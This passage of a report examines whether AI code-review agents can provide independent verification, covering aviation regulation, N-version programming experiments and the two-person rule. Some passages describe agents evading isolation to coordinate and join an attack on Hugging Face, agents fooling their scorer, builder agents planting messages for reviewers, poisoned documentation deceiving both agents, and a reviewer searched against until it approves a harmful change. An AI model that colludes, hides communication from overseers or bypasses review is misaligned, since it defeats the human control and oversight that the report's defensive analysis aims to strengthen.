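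The experiments also gave most reviewers ordinary code that nobody had written to deceive them. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite work by Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026) in which an attacker tried different descriptions of a harmful change on a local copy of the review system until one got past it. The attack succeeded in every case tested. A miss rate measured on honest mistakes therefore sets no upper limit on the miss rate for a dishonest author, who can search for changes the reviewer misses before submitting anything.

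### Where regulators and standards bodies stand

EASA (2026) set out the clearest position in a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. EASA says that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification, but people who rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C is based on the same principle, which EASA now applies explicitly to AI tools. A reviewer agent would therefore need qualification if its approval replaced a human review, but might not if it only commented.

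The paper does not settle whether a second AI agent can do the independent verification. If a second instance of the builder's model counted as independent, a company could avoid qualifying either instance, even though both might misread a request in the same way.

EASA's paper describes an approach, and the rules are still being written. The agency proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March, EASA had yet to respond, and a second proposal would adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on new guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little human intervention. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a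 separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

In the United States, the FAA's AI roadmap covers AI in aircraft and their operation, so it does not directly address coding or reviewing agents. But one of its principles is "Treat AI as a tool, not a human." Applied to software development, this would support the literal reading of DO-178C, under which a reviewer agent can count only as a tool, and a named person would remain responsible for the result.

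The automotive and industrial standards are at an earlier stage. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a workshop on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists two relevant ISO documents. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI and safety in road vehicles. ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, is still a draft and has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix may eventually give manufacturers more specific help than the ratings in ISO 26262, which apply to any software tool.

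Aviation's own AI standard (ARP6983 at SAE International, ED-324 at EUROCAE) is also unfinished. The joint committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Even then, the standard will not help much with reviewer agents. The committee describes it as covering machine learning built into aircraft and air-traffic systems, such as a model that recognises a runway from a camera image. An agent that checks source code on a developer's computer is not part of either. The first edition is also limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and to functions whose failure would be no worse than "major", the equivalent of Level C. A manufacturer that wants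 to rely on a reviewer agent for aircraft software will therefore still have to qualify it under DO-330, which was written for tools with a fixed list of functions.

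## Design diversity and failures that coincide

A company that cannot show that one reviewer agent misses few enough faults may add a second, hoping to multiply the two miss rates to get a much lower combined rate. Engineers of aircraft, railways and reactors once hoped for a similar benefit from writing the same program twice. Experiments showed that the benefit was real but usually much smaller than multiplying the rates would give.

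*Redundancy* means having more than one component for the same job, so the system can keep working if one fails. *Diversity* means the components differ, for example because separate teams wrote their software. *Statistical independence* means the failure of one component makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. A system can have redundancy without diversity, and even diverse components may not fail independently.

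*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how people hope diversity will work. They hope that teams who work differently will write different programs, and that these programs will fail on different occasions. A manager can arrange for different teams, but this protects the user only if the programs do fail on different occasions.

### Ariane 5 and Airbus

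The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, which measured its motion and orientation. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over immediately. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both failed at the same time. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began.

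The board blamed specification and design errors in the units' software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. A backup unit protects well against a broken part, because the same part is unlikely to break in both units at once, but it offers little protection against an error in software that both units run.

Identical copies can still help with some software errors. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software and survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures occurred only when a machine was in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. A second run of the same language model may likewise catch a defect that the first missed by chance, but probably not one that the model nearly always misses.

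Airbus gave its A320, A330 and A340 families redundant flight computers that differed from each other in processor and software. Certification did not rely on the different software, which Airbus treated as an extra reason for confidence in aircraft that depended on software more than any earlier airliner.

On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that help a wing produce lift at low speed. The system constantly compares the programs' outputs and disconnects after a short delay if they differ too much. The crew can land safely without the system. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red. Two versions are enough here because there is a safe response to any disagreement. A system that must keep running needs at least a third version to settle which answer to use. A merge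 gate can stop safely, like the railway signal, because the old payment code keeps running while someone looks into an objection.

Boeing decided against having separate teams write different versions of the software for its 777. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers, and Boeing considered those conversations an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

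Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse software. They considered this only weak evidence for diversity, because the individual programs may have been good enough on their own.

### N-version programming and the 1986 experiment

The most ambitious use of diversity is *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write separate programs from one specification. The system runs all of them on every input, and a voter picks the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

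The assumption that separately developed versions of a program fail independently was attractive because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. To be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, a tester must see it handle about 46,000 demands without a failure. If versions failed independently, an engineer could test each one to a modest standard and multiply the failure rates. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, because the joint failures a tester would have to count are too rare.

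At ordinary levels of reliability, researchers can test the independence assumption directly. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs written from one specification by students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. It first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove shared faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

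Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that only about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not fully explain them.

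One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point is between the other two and 0° if it is at one end. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another only 37 times, because their algorithms differed, but whenever the second failed, the first did too.

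About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. They suggested that compilers and tests may be better at catching individual slips, such as a wrong variable name, than at catching shared misunderstandings. If so, the faults that survive testing will tend to be the shared ones. That would be a problem for agentic pipelines, in which the reviewer sees a change only after linters and tests have removed the obvious slips.

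Avizienis and some of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked too casually, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed to a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. That experiment used a process close to the one the critics recommended, and its results also contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

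Knight and Leveson still found that voting reduced failures. In their experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a group of three, a reduction of about 17 times. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently, would have predicted about 0.000001 for a group. The observed rate was roughly 40 times that.

### Why separate programs fail together

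Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers never communicate. They attribute this to some inputs being harder than others.

Programmers could write many different programs from one specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of these possible programs that fail on it. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ over all inputs, written E[θ].

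Now choose two programs separately. On one particular input, the first fails with probability θ(*x*) and so does the second, and because the choices were separate, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The second equality rearranges the usual definition of variance. E[θ]² is the estimate that assumes independence, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The estimate is correct only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the first program's failure makes it more likely that the input is a hard one, and so more likely that the second program also fails.

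For example, suppose 99% of inputs are easy and each causes one program in 1,000 to fail, while the other 1% are hard and each causes half of all programs to fail.

| | Easy inputs (99%) | Hard inputs (1%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00599 |
| Two programs both fail | 0.000001 | 0.25 | about 0.0025 |
| Two programs both fail, assuming independence | – | – | about 0.000036 |

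The two programs fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When the first fails, the second also fails about 42% of the time (0.0025 / 0.00599), although it fails on only 0.6% of inputs overall.

A vote among three such programs removes nearly all the failures on easy inputs. It makes no difference on the hard ones, where the majority is wrong half the time, as a single program is. The overall failure rate therefore falls only from about 0.0060 to 0.0050. Voting makes failure more likely on any input that more than half of all programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three will fail 64.8% of the time, and larger groups will fail even more often.

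Even moderate variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions needed. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program failed on one input in 5,000 and the hardest inputs caused only 10% of programs to fail. A designer who assumed that versions fail independently would have ordered five to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but would have needed 17.

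The model assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives different languages, tests and analysis techniques as examples. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the same steps give

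P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The variance has become a covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. Suppose methods A and B each fail half the time on 1% of inputs and one time in 1,000 on the rest, as before, but the 1% is different for each method. Both then fail on about 0.000011 of inputs, less than a third of what independence predicts. Littlewood also finds, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, that deliberately different designs could in theory do better than independent ones. To get this benefit, a project has to find methods that tend to fail on different inputs, and two methods with different names may well fail on the same ones.

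### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming remained rare, largely because each additional version cost about as much as the first. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, with the original interceptor specification, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models in five coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model to write one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other attempts produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

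Twenty-seven of the 48 programs made no mistakes in a million tests. The other 21 often failed on the same inputs.

| Programs compared | Number | Coincident failures expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

Over all 48 programs, failures coincided 3.7 times as often as expected, compared with about ten times for the students. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so many that its failures would have coincided with those of other programs about 85 times by chance alone, which raises the expected number and lowers the ratio. The lower ratio therefore does not show that agents fail more independently than students do. Failures coincided 85 times as often as expected among the Rust programs and 155 times as often among the Pascal programs.

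Changing the language or the tool made identical failures slightly less common. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Among pairs from the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% among pairs from different tools. Their figures imply a similar drop for language, from about 63% of pairs in the same language to 55% in different ones. Each model ran in only one tool, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the tool. The 11 admitted programs from Codex, which ran GPT models, had no failures.

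Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a much smaller one would contain them.

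Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures, where the specification did not define how to compare nearly equal angles. The explanation is less convincing for the circle errors, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer. Knight and Leveson didn't think ambiguity caused their students' shared faults either. Clarifying a specification helps when it leaves something open, but agents can also share a wrong belief about a clear one.

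### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues next tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with a majority vote in each. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, which contributes 218 to the average of 387 failures per program. The other 47 programs averaged 173.

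A simple explanation for the remaining failures closely fits the published counts. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs contain the circle mistake and fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three that includes at least two of the 18 will then give the wrong answer on all 419. This is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups, so if the other programs never failed, the average number of failures per group would be 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or about 131. On these inputs, a single program is wrong with probability 18/48, or 37.5%, and a group of three with probability 31%. Voting removed nearly all the errors that only one program made, but only slightly reduced failures from the shared mistake.

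The experiment used a single specification and produced only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so a second run might have avoided some of the mistakes. It also provides no evidence that voting is the best use of the money. A team that happened to choose Codex would have had no failures with a single program, although it would not have known this in advance.

### Shared errors across models

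Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then grouped the rest in threes and fives and took a majority vote within each group.

They measured how much of the possible benefit from voting each kind of group achieved. Suppose the average program in a group solves 80% of problems completely, and the group would solve 90% if failures were independent. If the group actually solves 84%, voting has added four of a possible ten percentage points, and the group scores 0.4.

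| Programs in the group | Score for three | Score for five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| From the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

On average, 88% of single programs were fully correct, compared with 91% of groups of five. If the failures had been independent, about 95% of the groups would have been fully correct.

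Using different models helped far more than changing the prompt. One prompt gave a plain instruction, one asked for step-by-step reasoning and one asked for an unconventional solution, but the choice of prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. A team that runs one model under several personas should therefore check whether the personas find different defects before counting them as separate reviewers.

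The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the pair whose failures overlapped least, and groups of five drawn from them scored 0.69. Two of the weaker models did slightly worse in groups of five than alone. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which produced a fully correct program 98% of the time on its own, compared with 97% for the strongest mixed pair.

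The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On these, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. The expired session in the payment example is an edge case.

Programs can also share a misunderstanding without failing the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 partly correct programs for one problem, which had 16 different patterns of failure. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Comparing the tests they failed would have made these programs look more diverse than the ideas behind them.

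Most of the twelve models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the failures of newer models may overlap less. However, the models that Ron and colleagues tested were mostly more recent and still shared the circle mistake. Contest problems have unusually precise specifications. Nogueira and colleagues argue that if programs do not fail independently under these conditions, they are unlikely to fail independently in ordinary software, where requirements are vaguer.

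### From voting to review

Review differs from voting because the reviewer examines an existing program instead of producing a rival one. A defect escapes if the builder makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the relevant probability is the chance that the reviewer misses a defect *given that this builder made it*.

Littlewood and Miller's formula can describe this too, with building and reviewing as the two methods. Let *x* now be a situation that the software must handle, such as a customer who logs in again before retrying a payment. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder gets it wrong, and *r*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer would miss the error. Assuming that the two are independent within any one situation,

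P(defect escapes) = E[*b* *r*] = E[*b*] E[*r*] + Cov(*b*, *r*).

Dividing by E[*b*] gives the share of the builder's own defects that the reviewer misses.

A reviewer's miss rate on the builder's real defects can be much higher than its average miss rate. Suppose, as in the earlier figures, that the builder mishandles one in 1,000 ordinary situations and half of the unusual ones, which make up 1% of the total, and that the reviewer misses errors at the same rates. If a company plants faults evenly across all situations, it will measure a miss rate of 0.6%. But the reviewer will miss 42% of the builder's real defects, because most of them occur in the unusual situations, where the reviewer misses half of all errors.

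Knight and Leveson similarly argued that if many programmers make a certain error, the people who write the test data will probably make it too.

A reviewer may still do better than a second builder, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Sion and April's reviewer, which used the same model as the builder, sometimes caught the session faults that the builder's tests always missed. Reviewing is a different task from building, so it provides some of the deliberate difference that Littlewood and Miller had in mind, even when one model does both.

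Another advantage of review over voting is that one correct objection can be enough. Suppose three reviewers each miss a defect 60% of the time, independently of one another. If any one objection stops the change, the defect escapes 21.6% of the time. If a majority must object, it escapes 64.8% of the time, which is worse than with a single reviewer.

The drawback of blocking a change on any objection is more false alarms. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 5% of correct changes, the gate will block about 14% of them. Pipelines therefore often filter findings. Cloudflare's coordinator, for example, discards those it classifies as speculative. But a filter that drops a finding because only one reviewer reported it turns the review back into a vote, and the other reviewers may have missed the problem because they share a blind spot. Running the code to check such a finding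 would be better than dropping it.

### Why a second provider may or may not help

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, mixing models raised the score for groups of three from 0.27 to 0.44. In Sion and April's experiment, a reviewer using another provider's model caught fewer faults than one using the builder's own model. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

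When three copies of one model vote, an error that the model usually makes will usually get a majority. Replacing one or two of the copies with another model may prevent this, even if the new model makes more mistakes overall, as long as it makes them on different cases. Nogueira and colleagues' score also adjusts for the quality of the individual programs, so a mixed group can score well and still be less reliable than the best model alone.

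A reviewer adds something only if it catches defects the existing reviewer misses. Suppose half of a builder's defects concern sessions and half concern rounding. Reviewer A misses 50% of the session defects and 10% of the rounding defects. Reviewer B has the opposite strengths, missing 10% and 50%. Reviewer C is weaker than A at both, missing 60% and 20%. The table assumes that two reviews miss defects of the same kind independently.

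| Two reviews | Session defects missed by both | Rounding defects missed by both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A and C | 30% | 2% | 16% |

B is the most useful partner for A, although it is no better than A on average. C may be a worse choice than running A again, even if it comes from a different company and has different training data.

In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 was like C, because it detected no fault more often than the same-model reviewer did. Adding another run of the same-model reviewer would probably have helped at least as much as adding GPT-5.5. But the experiment replaced one reviewer with the other rather than running them together, and five runs per fault give only a rough estimate of each detection rate. A different second model could be more like B.

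A company can also give reviewers different methods without changing the model. In the payment example, one reviewer could compare the code with the request line by line. Another could list everything that might happen between two attempts to pay, such as a lost connection, a new login or a change of phone, then run each sequence on a test system and compare the charges with the bank's test records. The second reviewer would readily list a new login, which the first may never think of.

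To find out whether two reviewers complement each other, the company has to record each one's findings before any coordinator merges them. It can then compare those findings with defects that the builder actually made and that were found some other way, perhaps through a human audit or a customer's complaint. Suppose there are 200 of these defects, and each reviewer missed 40. If the misses were independent, the reviewers would have missed about eight of the same defects. If they missed 30 of the same defects, the second reviewer caught only ten of the 40 that got past the first.

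Even this count is probably too optimistic, because the auditors and the customers who complain may overlook some of the same things as the reviewers.

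## Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Combining reviewers helps when everyone wants the code to be right, but it does not stop a dishonest engineer who wants the double charge and can approve her own change. *Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive action so that no party can complete it alone. In software, this is usually a two-person rule, under which someone other than the author must approve a change before it enters the shared code.

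### Two keys to one lock

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock that requires two keys is safer than one that requires a single key. Different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

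Businesses had long used the same idea against fraud. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson argued that armed forces mainly want to keep data secret, while companies mainly want to keep it correct. Their model lets employees change important data only through approved programs, which keep the records consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping does. It also divides each transaction among several people. In a purchase, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. Someone who could do all three could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees might still conspire, and suggested assigning people at random, so that two conspirators would work on the same transaction only by chance.

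Nash and Poland, two British security consultants responding to Clark and Wilson, discussed *dynamic* separation of duty, in which an employee's duty can change from one transaction to the next. An employee may place one order and approve another, but may not do both for the same purchase. Code review works like this, since two programmers can approve each other's changes but not their own. Nash and Poland gave an example of a dynamic policy that the access controls in the US government's security criteria could not enforce by themselves. A fixed list of permissions is not enough, because the system also needs a record of who has already acted on the transaction. When an agent writes a change, that record should include the person who told it what to write.

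The rule is now part of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. Under the control on separation of duties, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, organisations must identify the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". It also bars the people who manage access from managing the audit records, because they could otherwise give themselves a permission and then erase the evidence. Open Security Architecture's version adds that organisations enforce the separation through their controls on accounts, access and identity. Permissions split between two accounts may look separate even though one person holds both.

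### What the rule guarantees

Suppose a change to the payment code needs approval from two parties. If one of them is dishonest, or an attacker has taken over her account, a harmful change still needs the other party's approval. The rule guarantees only that, and the other party may approve the change because he trusts her, is in a hurry or has the same wrong idea about retries.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, has the same limit. One of its examples is an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap, in which a contractor with access to the code changed it to redirect currency to themselves. Two-person review could have caught the change. But SLSA excludes code quality from its scope, so meeting its requirements does not show that the code is good.

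In the payment example, the two-person rule prevents the dishonest engineer from merging her session-based retry key on her own. It gives much less protection when a builder agent makes the same error by accident, because the second party then has to notice a mistake that no test catches. Noticing it depends on technical independence, which the rule does not require.

The guarantee depends on four conditions. The two parties must be distinct and accountable, each must hold credentials that the other cannot use, collusion must be risky, and the second party must examine what it approves. Two bank employees usually meet the first three already. They are different people with different passwords, and an employee who proposes a fraud to a colleague risks dismissal and prosecution if the colleague reports her. A company using two agents has to arrange all of this deliberately.

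### One developer runs both agents

Saltzer and Schroeder call whatever receives permissions in a computer system a "principal", and describe it as the "unit of accountability". A code-hosting platform can record a builder agent and a reviewer agent as two principals. But nobody can discipline an agent, so the person who runs it has to answer for what it does, and if one developer runs both agents, that developer is the only accountable party.

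That developer can also merge a harmful change on her own. She tells the builder to tie the retry key to the login session and tells the reviewer that sessions are outside the scope of the review. The platform then records the author and approver under different names, although she directed both. She could also rerun the reviewer with its instructions unchanged until it happens to approve.

The company should give control of the reviewer to someone who cannot direct the builder. The dishonest developer would then again need another person to collude with her. Using a different model for the reviewer would not help, because she would still control its instructions. Under the two-person rule, a company should count the people who control the agents, not the agents themselves.

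### When separate instances cooperate

Two agents might also act together without any instruction from a person. The best evidence so far comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared service for installing software. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

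Separate sessions therefore do not make agents separate parties. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "least common mechanism", is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share, because each is a possible path for information between them. In a review pipeline, such a path could be a package store, a cache, a shared memory file or the comments on an old pull request. A company that relies on isolation should list these paths and close the ones it does not need. It can't close all of them, because the reviewer has to read the builder's code, which can itself contain a message.

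Many of the agents in the incident had received impossible tasks, so they had a common interest in fooling the program that scored them. A code reviewer with no stake in whether a change merges has less reason to help the builder, but one whose training rewarded it for merged changes would share the builder's interest in merging. The exact numbers are less certain than the fact that a large group cooperated. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked some of the communication from the incident.

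Collusion is also less risky for agents. A dishonest engineer takes a risk each time she approaches a colleague, but a builder agent can leave a request for the reviewer in a code comment and lose nothing if the reviewer ignores it. Clark and Wilson's suggestion of choosing people at random might help. If the merge gate picks one of several different reviewers after the builder has finished, neither the builder nor an outside attacker can prepare a message for a particular reviewer. Choosing at random among copies of one model would achieve little, since a message that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

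### Two agents share a credential

A credential is whatever proves an identity to a computer system, such as a password or an access token. Suppose a company gives its builder agent and reviewer agent the same token because that is easier to set up. An attacker who tricks the builder into revealing the token can then both submit a harmful change and approve it.

The same thing can happen when an agent works on the laptop of a developer who is already logged in to the code-hosting platform. The agent may be able to submit a change under its own name and approve it under the developer's. She would appear in the record as an independent human reviewer without having seen the change. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to keep human owners' credentials away from agents.

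*Threats and mitigations*, a page from an early, superseded version of SLSA, describes someone who creates a pull request from a second account, then approves and merges it from her main one. The remedy is to link every account to a specific person and require approval from two different people. Agents can pose the same problem, so the company should record who controls each account as well as which agent uses it.

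The builder's credential should allow it to submit changes but not approve them, and the reviewer's should allow the opposite. Neither agent should be able to issue new credentials or change the other's permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a user who cannot open a file may still be able to change the rule that forbids it, or change who is allowed to edit that rule. Similarly, a builder that can edit the list of approvers could add an account it controls.

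### Both agents read the same malicious text

Separate owners and credentials do not protect against an attacker who deceives both agents with the same text. Suppose the payment builder reads a software library's documentation, where an attacker has added a sentence saying that retry keys must include the session ID. The reviewer checks the code against the same page, finds that it follows the documentation, and approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder's guarantee against a single deception holds only if that deception cannot reach both keyholders.

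Using different models may make the text less likely to persuade both agents, but an attacker can keep trying. If both agents accept the harmful change in 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The reviewer should therefore work from sources that an outsider cannot edit, such as the company's written decision on when two requests belong to one payment. It should not automatically receive the web pages, support tickets and chat messages that the builder read. The attacker may still get text into the code, so a payment change also needs an approver who will not mistake instructions in the code for instructions from the company. A payments engineer can also be deceived, but is unlikely to be deceived by the same text as a language model.

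### A person approves code they asked an agent to write

An engineer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it. The platform lists the agent as the author and the engineer as the approver, so the change appears to have involved two parties. But a dishonest engineer can ask the agent for a session-based retry key and approve it herself. At Stripe, a second engineer's review prevents this.

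GitHub applied the same principle when it introduced its Copilot coding agent in May 2025. In repositories that required approval, the developer who had given the agent a task could not approve the resulting pull request. GitHub's AI reviewer could leave comments at that time, but these did not count as an approval. Claude Ship is more permissive because it has an option to count a change's author towards the required human approvals. If a team uses this option and treats the engineer who instructed the agent as the author, the changes she requests have no separation of duties.

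SLSA's requirements for source code are stricter. Version 1.2 of the specification added levels for how organisations control changes. At Level 4, the highest, SLSA's *Source* requires "two trusted persons" to review every change to protected branches, the versions of the code that the organisation guards against unauthorised edits. The level is for organisations that want strong protection against one party making a harmful change alone.

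On an ordinary reading, "persons" excludes agents. An SLSA working draft, since superseded, made this explicit by defining a trusted person as a human who may propose and approve changes. It separately defined a "trusted robot" as automation that an organisation authorises to propose changes, approve them or both. Under these definitions, an organisation could let an agent approve a change, but the agent would not count as either of the two persons.

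*Threats and mitigations* suggests how to count approvals when an agent is the author. A change proposed by a trusted person must be approved by one other trusted person, or by two trusted people if the proposer is not trusted. The page also requires two-person review of changes by robot accounts, because an attacker might otherwise use such an account to avoid review.

A company can apply the rule to agents by treating the person who requested a change as its author, so that someone else has to approve it. Some changes have no obvious requester, for example when a scheduled agent updates an outdated library. Two people should then approve the change, or one person who had no part in setting up the agent. This level of approval would be sensible for changes to payment code but excessive for a spelling correction.

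### A second signature without a second look

Even when the author and reviewer are different people, the reviewer may approve a change without examining it. The rule then gives little protection, though the expectation of a proper check may still deter a dishonest author.

Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses must check a dose of medicine. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, and for the other 231 the nurses skipped some or all of the check. Where double-checking was required, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less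 common when nurses double-checked a dose that didn't require it, but they may have been more careful on those occasions for other reasons.

The second nurse was present in nearly all the required cases, so a record of signatures would have looked excellent. But the check was weak because she usually heard the first nurse's answer before forming her own. An engineer who reads an agent's confident summary of its change before reviewing the change is in much the same position.

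Reviewers find it harder to approve changes carefully when they have more of them to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by April 2026 the number was 2.31 times its earlier level. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

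| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of changes with no human review therefore rose from 11% to 32%. The total also grew, so the number of such changes rose roughly ninefold, if both comparisons start from early 2025. No second person checked these changes, unless someone read them without leaving a record.

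The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had examined the additional changes as closely as before, they would probably have commented on more of them, although an engineer can study a change carefully and find nothing to say. Vercel's many quick approvals also suggest less careful review.

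He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts remained a small and slightly declining share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but people may have given AI the safer changes. Neither measure helps much in judging protection against a dishonest insider, who will try to write a change that nobody notices or reverts. The company was also an unusually favourable place to introduce AI, with no limits on developers' use of the tools.

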